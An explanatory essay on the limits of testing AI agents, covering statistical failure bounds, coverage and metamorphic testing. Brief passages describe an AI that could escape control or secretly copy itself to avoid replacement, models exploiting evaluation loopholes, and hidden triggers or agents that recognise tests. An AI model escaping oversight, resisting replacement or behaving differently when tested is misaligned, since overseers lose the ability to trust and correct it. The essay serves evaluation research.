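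Models from different companies may differ because their developers want different things. The results for five OpenAI models are more informative, because OpenAI trains all of them to follow the same published spec. Three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (itself one of the five), each read the whole spec and judged whether an answer complied, and the majority verdict counted. On 1,000 randomly chosen requests, all five models complied in 76.1 per cent of cases and all five failed to comply in 1.1 per cent. On 1,000 requests that had divided the OpenAI models, the figures were 17.9 and 5.1 per cent. When models give quite different answers and all of them break the spec, the spec itself may be at fault.

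The graders often disagreed as well. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 36.5 and o3 35.5, which makes an average of 40 per cent. Graders who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 52 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The actual pairs agreed between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent on average. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds chance, is then

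(0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.42,

where 1 would be perfect agreement.

One disputed answer gave a parent a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 judged that this complied with the spec because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back against requests that go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the spec also allows users to have their own material transformed.

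Zhang and colleagues describe two faults in the spec. First, its principles sometimes conflict, so that helping with a risky request breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. *A*(*s*), the set of allowed actions, is then empty. Second, the spec sometimes doesn't address a difference that matters. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The graders passed all the answers, though some were clearly more useful. Here *A*(*s*) is too large, and a test based on the spec can't distinguish a good answer from a merely permissible one.

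These numbers don't measure how often right answers are missing in ordinary use, since the researchers built every request around a conflict. Disagreement between graders also doesn't prove that there is no right answer, because one of them may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues did check the disagreements, and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the spec rather than to oversight. But even when a document has a real gap, its author may be able to fill it at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the disagreements to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. A developer who does this makes the choice that Hart thought lawmakers had to make when the toy car arrived, but she can make some of these choices before release.

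### When the danger is part of the situation

Some situations are left out of the test suite because the test itself could do the damage. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an advanced AI that has a real opportunity to escape human control, and whose developers rely on it to turn the opportunity down. They can't check this by giving it the opportunity, because if it accepts, they may not get a second try. They have to infer its behaviour on dangerous inputs from its behaviour on safe ones, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

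Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* by contrasting AI with cars. Carmakers can crash-test cars and have drivers try them on quiet roads, and if they miss a fault, they can usually recall the car after a handful of accidents. AI developers may be more like King Lear, who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they had power, but could only watch how they behaved while he still held it.

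Besides danger, Carlsmith describes other obstacles to testing. Developers can't yet observe how an AI would behave if it were far more intelligent, or if someone had really cured cancer, and they can run only a few tests of tasks that take months. He also gives reasons not to exaggerate the problem. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one, and he notes that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

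Both writers are mainly concerned with systems that might knowingly act against their developers. Danger is less of an obstacle to testing for simple misreading. An agent's behaviour depends on its input, so if a simulated drive gives it exactly the same input as the real one, it will delete the same files, apart from any randomness, and only copies will be lost. The difficulty returns when testers can't reproduce the input. During a real clean-up lasting several weeks, clients write in to ask for documents, colleagues move folders, and other firms' systems respond to what the agent has done. No tester can script all of that, and running the agent on the real drive would put the archive at risk.

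### Describing a situation and being in it

An easy way to test a model for dangerous behaviour is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that feeds the model information and turns its output into actions. A questionnaire tests the model without the scaffold. Using it to judge an agent assumes that the model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in another.

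They illustrate the difference with an AI that works inside the company that made it. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short text stating that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it will. In the realistic version, the agent receives a stream of office material, including messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model, and a file with instructions for installing it. Nothing in this material states that the agent is about to be replaced or that it could do anything about it. The possible responses also differ, since the questionnaire calls for a yes or no while the agent can run commands and use tools.

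This difference especially weakens tests for misreading. The question "Would you delete a legal archive that the firm has a duty to keep?" reveals the right answer, just as a declared limit in a prompt does. One questionnaire that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss asks a model to imagine being a babysitter and to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Picking the right option shows that a model can recognise a bad act when someone labels it, which the literal-minded office agent could probably do too.

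Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that whether answers carry over to agents is still an open empirical question. Their objection also has less force against the work of Zhang and colleagues, because the requests in that work resemble messages people send to a chatbot and the behaviour being tested is the written answer itself. The objection would apply if someone used those results to predict what an agent with access to a drive will do.

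The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises concerns about pre-deployment tests in general, not just questionnaires. It describes the evaluation gap and warns that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. The warning is about capabilities rather than misread instructions, and it says only that testers may miss serious problems.

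A better test of the office agent would give it a realistic drive of files and let it work. The archive should have no helpful label, and the firm's duty to keep it should appear only where an employee would find it, perhaps on page nine of a retention policy. Building such a drive takes far longer than writing a question, so a tester with a fixed budget must choose between many described situations and a few realistic ones.

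## What a clean test record shows about failure rates

A developer may be able to show that her agent seldom misreads instructions even if she cannot prove that it never does. The simplest statistical bound on the failure rate requires only a test suite in which the agent passed every test.

Suppose the agent misreads any given instruction with probability *p*, and the developer draws *n* test instructions independently from the same mix that customers will send. The agent passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would take a great deal of luck. The developer decides to disregard luck of less than 1 in 20, and solves

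(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If an agent passes *n* tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.1 per cent.

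An agent that carries out a million instructions a day could stay within that limit and still misread 1,000 a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test record doesn't rule out 1,000. Lowering the limit to one misreading a day takes 3 million clean tests, and one a year takes more than a billion. In general, the developer needs three times as many clean tests as the agent will receive instructions in a period to limit the expected number of misreadings in that period to one.

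### Which failures the bound covers

The tester could not learn from a thousand folders of clutter which reading her agent follows, but those folders do count towards this bound, because it covers all instructions and most real instructions involve only clutter. The bound is therefore easy to misinterpret. Suppose the literal reading leads to a wrong action in one instruction out of 1,000. An agent that always follows the literal reading then has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which is just within the bound.

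To estimate how often the agent goes wrong when the readings conflict, the developer can use only the tests in which they do, about three of her 3,000. With three such tests and no failures, solving (1 − *q*)³ = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 63 per cent on *q*, the agent's failure rate in these cases.

The limit also depends on the oracle. If the oracle detects only half of all misreadings, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. If it never detects a certain kind, such as deleting decoy files that look like clutter, the tests set no limit on that kind. The tests also have to be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 test drives by renaming the files on sixty originals, the effective number of tests is closer to sixty, which gives a limit of about 5 per cent.

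### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers dealt with this arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

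In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester can expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at these levels.

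Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and each is a chance to fail. If a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They add that such systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody also has to check the answers.

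The office agent is a slow system in this sense. If each simulated clean-up takes a minute, ten thousand copies of the agent could run the billion or so tests needed to support a limit of one misreading a year in under 80 days. But if a person needed one minute to check each result, the checking would take about 10,000 people working for a year. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue more generally that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the software that runs the tests now matter more.

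They also reject a common misreading of their paper, that testing can never demonstrate a failure probability below some fixed figure such as 10⁻⁴. What a developer can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Some industries avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 clean tests are enough to support that figure.

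### Repairs and second opinions

Developers rarely get a clean record at the first attempt. They find a failure, repair the software and test again. They can't count the earlier passes towards the new version, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. So if an agent fails one test in 3,000 and its developer retrains it, she can't apply the rule of three to the 2,999 passes.

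Repeated repair also improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give data for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent errors are found early, and those that remain cause errors only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

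Another shortcut is to multiply error rates. If one agent misreads one instruction in 1,000 and a second agent with the same error rate checks its work, both will be wrong only once in a million, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli show how much the result depends on this condition. They report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

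Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests a hard input, on which the other is also more likely to fail. If decoy files fool both agents and turn up in one clean-up in 1,000, the pair fails about that often. To show that the pair fails less than once in a million clean-ups, the developer has to test the pair itself 3 million times.

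### What prior evidence adds

The 95 per cent in the rule of three means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would pass every test less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. To calculate that probability, the developer has to start with an estimate of how likely each possible rate is, then use Bayes' rule to update it with the test results.

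Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate. After the software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, her probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. If we count instructions instead of hours, 3,000 clean tests justify even odds that the agent will handle the next 3,000 instructions correctly. An agent that handles a million instructions a day gets through 3,000 in just over four minutes. The probability that it goes a whole day without a misreading is 3,000 ÷ 1,003,000, or 0.3 per cent.

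An observer with relevant experience can do better. Her formula is

((*b* + *t*₀) ÷ (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ,

where *a* and *b* express what she believed before the tests. If *a* is 1, then *b* works like a number of clean instructions that she credits to the agent in advance. Suppose she credits it with a million. Before running any test, she gives it a 50 per cent chance of a day without a misreading. After 3,000 clean tests, she gives it 50.07 per cent. Almost all her confidence was there at the start. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe in the million hours before she begins.

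One possible basis for such a belief is the developer's record with earlier products. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After nine reliable agents in a row, the probability that the tenth is reliable would be 10/11, or 91 per cent. This assumes that the tenth resembles the others, and software engineers have no accepted measure of resemblance. Adding a good record to a clean test suite raises confidence, but not dramatically.

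Clean tests can be much stronger evidence if there is a real chance that the agent is perfect, which Rushby defines as never failing. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe good development practice as evidence for perfection rather than for any particular failure rate. Suppose the developer starts with a 50 per cent probability that her agent is perfect. If imperfect agents misread one instruction in 100, then 3,000 clean tests make her almost certain that hers is perfect. If they misread one in 100,000, the same tests raise the probability only to 50.7 per cent. The second case is more realistic for an agent whose common mistakes have already been found and trained away.

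### When the tests do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble use, which the developer can't know for certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely assert a claim about reliability with certainty, so expert judgement will still play a part. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent sure that her tests resemble use, and takes the failure rate to be at most 0.1 per cent if they do. If they don't, she has no upper limit on the failure rate. The chance that the agent misreads the next instruction could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1 per cent. More tests of the same sort can reduce the 0.1 per cent, but not the 5 per cent chance that the tests don't resemble use.

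Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that the same software can seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong such a prediction can be.

Consider two agents. The first is safe. The second behaves exactly like the first unless the input has a certain feature, which Srivastava calls a trigger. The trigger occurs with probability ε in a test and δ in use. *L* is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer runs *m* tests on one of the agents, without knowing which, and estimates its average loss in use. Whatever method she uses, her expected error for at least one of the agents is no less than

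(δ*L* ÷ 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the trigger appears in none of her tests. The two agents then produce the same record, so she must give both the same estimate. Their true losses differ by at least δ*L*, so the best she can do is guess the midpoint, which is off by at least δ*L*/2 for each agent. Srivastava's proof uses a slightly looser inequality, which lowers the guaranteed error to δ*L*/4.

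Suppose the office agent deletes contracts that exist only as scanned images with names like "scan0047". Such contracts occur in one test in 10,000, but in one in five clean-ups at an old law firm. With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2, *L* = 1 and *m* = 1,000, the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, an error of 4.5 percentage points. About nine in ten test suites contain no scanned contract. For those suites, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, but the agent fails in 20 per cent of the law firm's clean-ups.

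A trigger needn't be sinister. Srivastava mentions a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. (An agent that recognises tests is the extreme case, with ε near 0 and δ near 1.)

The formula describes the worst case, and Srivastava states that it does not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of a different theorem still contains an abandoned calculation, but the bound rests on a standard statistical argument short enough to check by hand.

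The paper is less clear about where a large gap between ε and δ comes from. A second theorem covers a tester who chooses each test based on earlier answers. To defeat this tester, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs. The guaranteed error is then only (ε*L* ÷ 4)(1 − *m*ε), about 0.00002 in the example, because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in use as in the tests. Srivastava notes that this construction cannot make δ much larger than ε, and attributes large gaps to privileged information in deployment, such as a secret key for producing triggers. That is right for randomly scattered triggers, but a large gap can arise without privileged information when triggers are concentrated in certain places, as snow is on the world's roads.

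For ordinary misreadings, then, the gap is more likely to come from customers who differ from the test set. If the tester learns of the difference and puts scanned contracts in one test in 100, the chance that 1,000 tests include none falls to 0.004 per cent, and the bound falls almost to zero.

A developer whose tests don't match use exactly can still apply a version of the rule of three if she assumes that no kind of situation is more than *k* times as common in use as in her tests. The failure rate in use is then at most *k* times the rate in testing, so the limit becomes 3*k*/*n*. If *k* is 10, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 30,000 clean tests. For the scanned contracts, *k* is 2,000, so the same limit requires 6 million. This assumption is a test hypothesis, and no value of *k* satisfies it if some kind of situation occurs in use but could never have come up in the tests.

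### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the agent came to failing. One agent might spare an archive in 99,999 of 100,000 runs and another in only 60 of 100, yet both could pass a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

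For each query, Jones and colleagues measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with a high one. A larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test set, so they study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries and extend that trend to the size of the deployment.

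Jones and colleagues model how the failure probability of the worst query in *n*, the one most likely to cause the failure, rises with *n*. Each time *n* grows tenfold, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor. Suppose the worst test query in 100 leads the office agent to delete something important with probability 0.01 per cent, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability 0.1 per cent. The natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives −5.2, which is a probability of 0.6 per cent for the worst query in 10,000. Multiplying twice more gives a forecast of about 5 per cent for the worst in a million. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test set.

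The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86 per cent were when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

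The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise the same objection to questionnaires.

These forecasts come without a confidence level, and a tenfold error is the difference between 100 and 1,000 misreadings a day. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries but not in their kind, and they note that users may use a model in new settings and that attackers adapt. The method would fail on the scanned contracts if none of the test drives had any, because neither the ten highest scores nor the trend would reflect the problem.

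Research in 2026 has concentrated on measuring rare events with less computation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, because events too rare to see in development will occur regularly at the scale of public use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which plain sampling is impractical. It proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

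In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a rare event. They have the model begin many answers, then use its internal activity to repeatedly shift effort towards those that seem to be heading for the event. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

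To use any of these methods, a developer must first define the event she is looking for. For the office agent, that event is deleting something the manager would have wanted to keep. Even the most efficient search relies on an oracle to recognise such a deletion.

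## Coverage-based testing

Statistical bounds require thousands of tests partly because the tester draws her cases at random, and most random cases repeat what earlier ones have shown. After a few archives in folders called "Legal", she learns almost nothing from another. In coverage-based testing, she chooses cases deliberately. She lists the features that could affect whether the agent acts correctly, then tests every feature, or every combination of a few features. *Coverage* is the share of these features or combinations that the tests include. If the list is complete and failures depend only on small combinations of the listed features, a few dozen tests can achieve more than a million random ones.

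### From branches to flight software

A tester can run fewer tests by dividing inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups whose members she expects the program to handle alike, and testing one member of each. This expectation is the uniformity hypothesis. If she can read the code, she can also list parts of the program for the tests to cover. *Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement, *branch coverage* requires them to take every branch, and *path coverage* requires them to follow every route from start to finish.

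The simple program described earlier guards the manager's drive by checking the retention list, backups and the manager's confirmation. Two tests are enough to achieve branch coverage, one in which the file meets all three conditions and one in which only the confirmation is missing. If the programmer forgot the check for backups, the program would still pass both tests.

The most critical flight software, level A, has to meet a stricter criterion called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, defines this as requiring tests to show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Four tests are enough for the manager's rule. One meets all three conditions, and each of the others breaks a different one. The test with a backup would reveal the forgotten check.

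The faulty code contains only two conditions, so a tester who derives her tests from the code needs only three, none of which has to involve a backup. Code coverage cannot reveal that a piece of code is missing. Aircraft engineers therefore derive their tests from the requirements and use code coverage to find code that those tests did not exercise.

A tester may stop once she reaches full coverage, but full coverage does not prove that the program is correct. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explained that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and that conclusions drawn without testing every input are dangerous. They gave this as one reason the industry relies on coverage. Two decades after Howden's proof, Zhu and colleagues likewise described the exact relationship between coverage and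 correctness as unclear.

Another way to assess a test suite is to make many copies of a program, put a small fault in each, and count how many of these "mutants" the suite catches. A tester could do the same for the office agent by prompting one copy to take the manager's instructions literally everywhere, and another to take them literally except in folders called "Legal". A suite that misses the second copy needs more varied archives. The score is useful, but it measures only how well the suite catches misreadings that somebody thought to plant.

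### Ten features with five values each

Suppose archives differ in folder name, file format and language, with two possibilities for each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Folder name | Format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Legal" | text | English |
| 2 | "Legal" | scan | French |
| 3 | client's surname | text | French |
| 4 | client's surname | scan | English |

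An agent that deletes all scans in folders named after clients would fail test 4, but one that deletes only the French scans in those folders would pass every test, because that fault depends on three features at once.

The savings grow quickly with longer lists. Ten features with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Any two features have 25 pairs of values, and one test can include only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. But each test includes a pair of values for each of the 45 pairs of features, so a well-designed set of tests can cover the value pairs for all of them at the same time. Such a set is called a *covering array*.

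Up to six features with five values each need exactly 25 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 29 as the minimum for seven features, so ten need at least 29. In the tables that Colbourn and colleagues (2010) compiled, the best design for ten features has 36 tests. The true minimum is often unknown, so the table below gives the proven lower limit and the size of the best design in those tables.

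| Every combination of | Tests needed for ten features with five values |
|---|---|
| 2 features | 29–36 |
| 3 features | 145–185 |
| 4 features | 725–1,245 |
| 5 features | 3,625–8,169 |
| 6 features | 16,875–44,368 |
| all 10 features | 9,765,625 |

A person could decide in a day or two what the office agent should do with each of 36 simulated drives, but not with each of 44,368. Whether this work is feasible therefore depends largely on how many features the tests need to combine.

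### How many conditions does a failure need?

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA looked for an answer in records of real failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred only when an altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of settings would find this failure.

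Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies. One study covered 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 of which had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of values could have detected the faults in 97 per cent of those 109, and the most complicated failure required four conditions. In another study, of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70 per cent of failures, and no failure required more than six. For Apache, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* attributes roughly 40 per cent of failures to a single value, another 30 per cent to pairs, and almost 90 per cent to three or fewer conditions.

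In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, testing all pairs of conditions found over 80 per cent of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that testing combinations of four to six conditions could come close to exhaustive testing. The data did not clearly show, as they had expected, that bugs in finished products need rarer combinations than bugs in software under development.

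NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that it may not find every defect. It reports several studies in which testing combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This evidence is impressive, but it comes from failures that somebody could diagnose. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions behind the failure. A failure that takes eight conditions is harder to reproduce and explain than one that takes two, so the missing cases may involve more conditions.

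Kuhn and colleagues also restrict their claim to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have few values, or values that testers can safely group. The office agent meets neither condition. It may take hundreds of steps to clean a drive, each affecting the next, and its input is text, which has no fixed list of variables. Failures in ordinary programs also tend to involve small combinations of variables because a typical line of code checks only one or two. A neural network combines all the words of a request in every answer, so the NIST figures cannot be used to estimate how many features of a request might combine to make the network misread it.

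### Coverage for trained networks

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the software runs much the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates beyond a chosen threshold. Its program altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. These disagreements pointed to possible errors without an oracle, a separate source of correct answers.

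The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage did not hold up well. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests that deliberately increased neuron coverage, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images, and a narrower spread of answers (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). A plausible explanation is that a branch in a program usually exists for a reason a programmer could state, whereas a neuron may contribute to many unrelated judgements, so activating it once reveals little about any of them.

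Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) had already proposed *surprise adequacy*, which measures how far a network's internal activity on a test differs from its activity on the training examples. A good test suite includes inputs with many different degrees of surprise. The measure can only identify unfamiliar inputs that the tester already has.

Carmakers mostly list features of the driving situation rather than parts of the neural network. For a car that cuts in ahead, the list might include both cars' speeds, the gap between them, the weather and the type of road. The standard ISO 21448 applies when nothing in a driving system is broken but its design is inadequate for the situation, as when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers try to make the known hazards safe and to discover the unknown ones, until they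 can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard therefore treats the list as incomplete from the start. Carmakers also have an advantage over people testing an office agent, because a collision is easier to recognise than a misread instruction.

Language models now write many of the scenarios used to test other language models. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to play the user and simulate the tools, and another to score the conversation. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, takes a description of one behaviour and generates scenarios to test for it. *SNARE* did similar work in 2026 for agents that exceed their instructions.

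Automation makes large test suites easy to build, but their coverage can still be low. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that testers can calculate the share of combinations that any suite covers, however it was built. For their stress test of model specs, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 pairs of values, at most 2.7 per cent of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs. That was enough to find conflicts, but a developer who read only that the test used 300,000 requests might not realise how few of the possible pairs it covered.

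### Checking relations between answers

A scenario is of little use without a way to score the result. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998, partly avoids this problem by checking whether the answers to related inputs are related as they should be. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but she knows that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). If a program gives different results for 1.234 and π − 1.234, beyond rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. In *DeepTest* (2018), Tian, Pei and colleagues applied the idea to driving by adding rain or fog to pictures of a road and checking that the steering angle hardly changed.

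Several relations should hold for the office agent:

- If the manager rephrases her request without changing its meaning, the agent should delete the same files.
- If she changes "a year" to "two years", the agent should delete no file that it would have spared before.
- If someone adds a holiday photo to the drive, the contracts should be as safe as they were.

A tester can check these relations on thousands of drives without deciding what should happen to any file. But the relations detect only inconsistency, so an agent that consistently follows the literal reading would pass every check, deleting the archive however the manager phrases her request.

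A better relation holds for the intended reading but not for the literal one. The tester could make two copies of a drive and, in one copy, add a sentence to the retention policy saying that the firm must keep contracts for ten years. An agent that follows the intended reading should then keep at least some contracts in that copy that it deletes from the other. An agent that follows only the words of the instruction would treat both copies alike. The tester still has to know that the policy matters, but she no longer needs to know the right answer for every contract.

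### What happens when the instruction changes

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether models that follow an instruction also follow close variants of it. They started with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A language model wrote nine "cousin prompts" for each. Three rephrased the request, three added a compatible extra requirement, and three changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. Another model checked the variants for mistakes, and it caught 2,997 of 3,000 flawed cases the researchers planted to test it.

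GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, passing 95.9 per cent of the original prompts. It passed both the original and all nine variants in 78.4 per cent of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one even if the wording makes no difference. If GPT-5 had a 95.9 per cent chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66 per cent of the time (0.959¹⁰). The lower score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 failed a fifth of the reworded prompts, but it does show that the model could pass a prompt and still fail a close variant of it.

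Rephrasing caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4 per cent of cases, compared with 88.7 per cent for changed details and 86.5 per cent for added requirements. A pilot experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, raises a more serious problem for equivalence classes. Dong and colleagues varied the requested length in steps of ten words and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail, even though hardly any tester would have put 600 and 610 in different classes.

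Most of these failures may not be misreadings. A model that writes 620 words after a request for at most 610 has probably understood the request and miscounted. The study supports the more limited conclusion that inputs may look equivalent to a tester but not be equivalent for the model. It does not measure how well the models did the underlying task, such as giving good advice on sleep.

In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes for testing robots in which the same objects allow many different tasks, so that a robot has to use the instruction to choose the right one. If a table holds only one block and one bowl, a robot can put the block in the bowl without using the instruction. They measured the variety of tasks as the entropy of the task given the scene, which was 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO, an established set of robot tests. This is equivalent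 to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks rather than fewer than two.

Guo and colleagues also scored whether a robot attempted the right thing separately from whether it succeeded, so that clumsiness would not count as misunderstanding. In scenes about spatial relations, the control model π0.5 scored 99.1 per cent for intent on familiar set-ups, but 45.5 per cent when the objects swapped positions and the instruction stayed the same. The same change took an earlier model, π0, from 98.2 per cent to zero. In scenes about colour, size and shape, π0.5 fell from 100 per cent to 32.4 per cent when the layout stayed the same but the instruction combined familiar words in new ways. π0.5 did use the words, since it scored only 16 per cent on the familiar spatial scenes when the instruction was blank. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models treat an instruction as a label for a task they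 have practised, without understanding what its parts mean.

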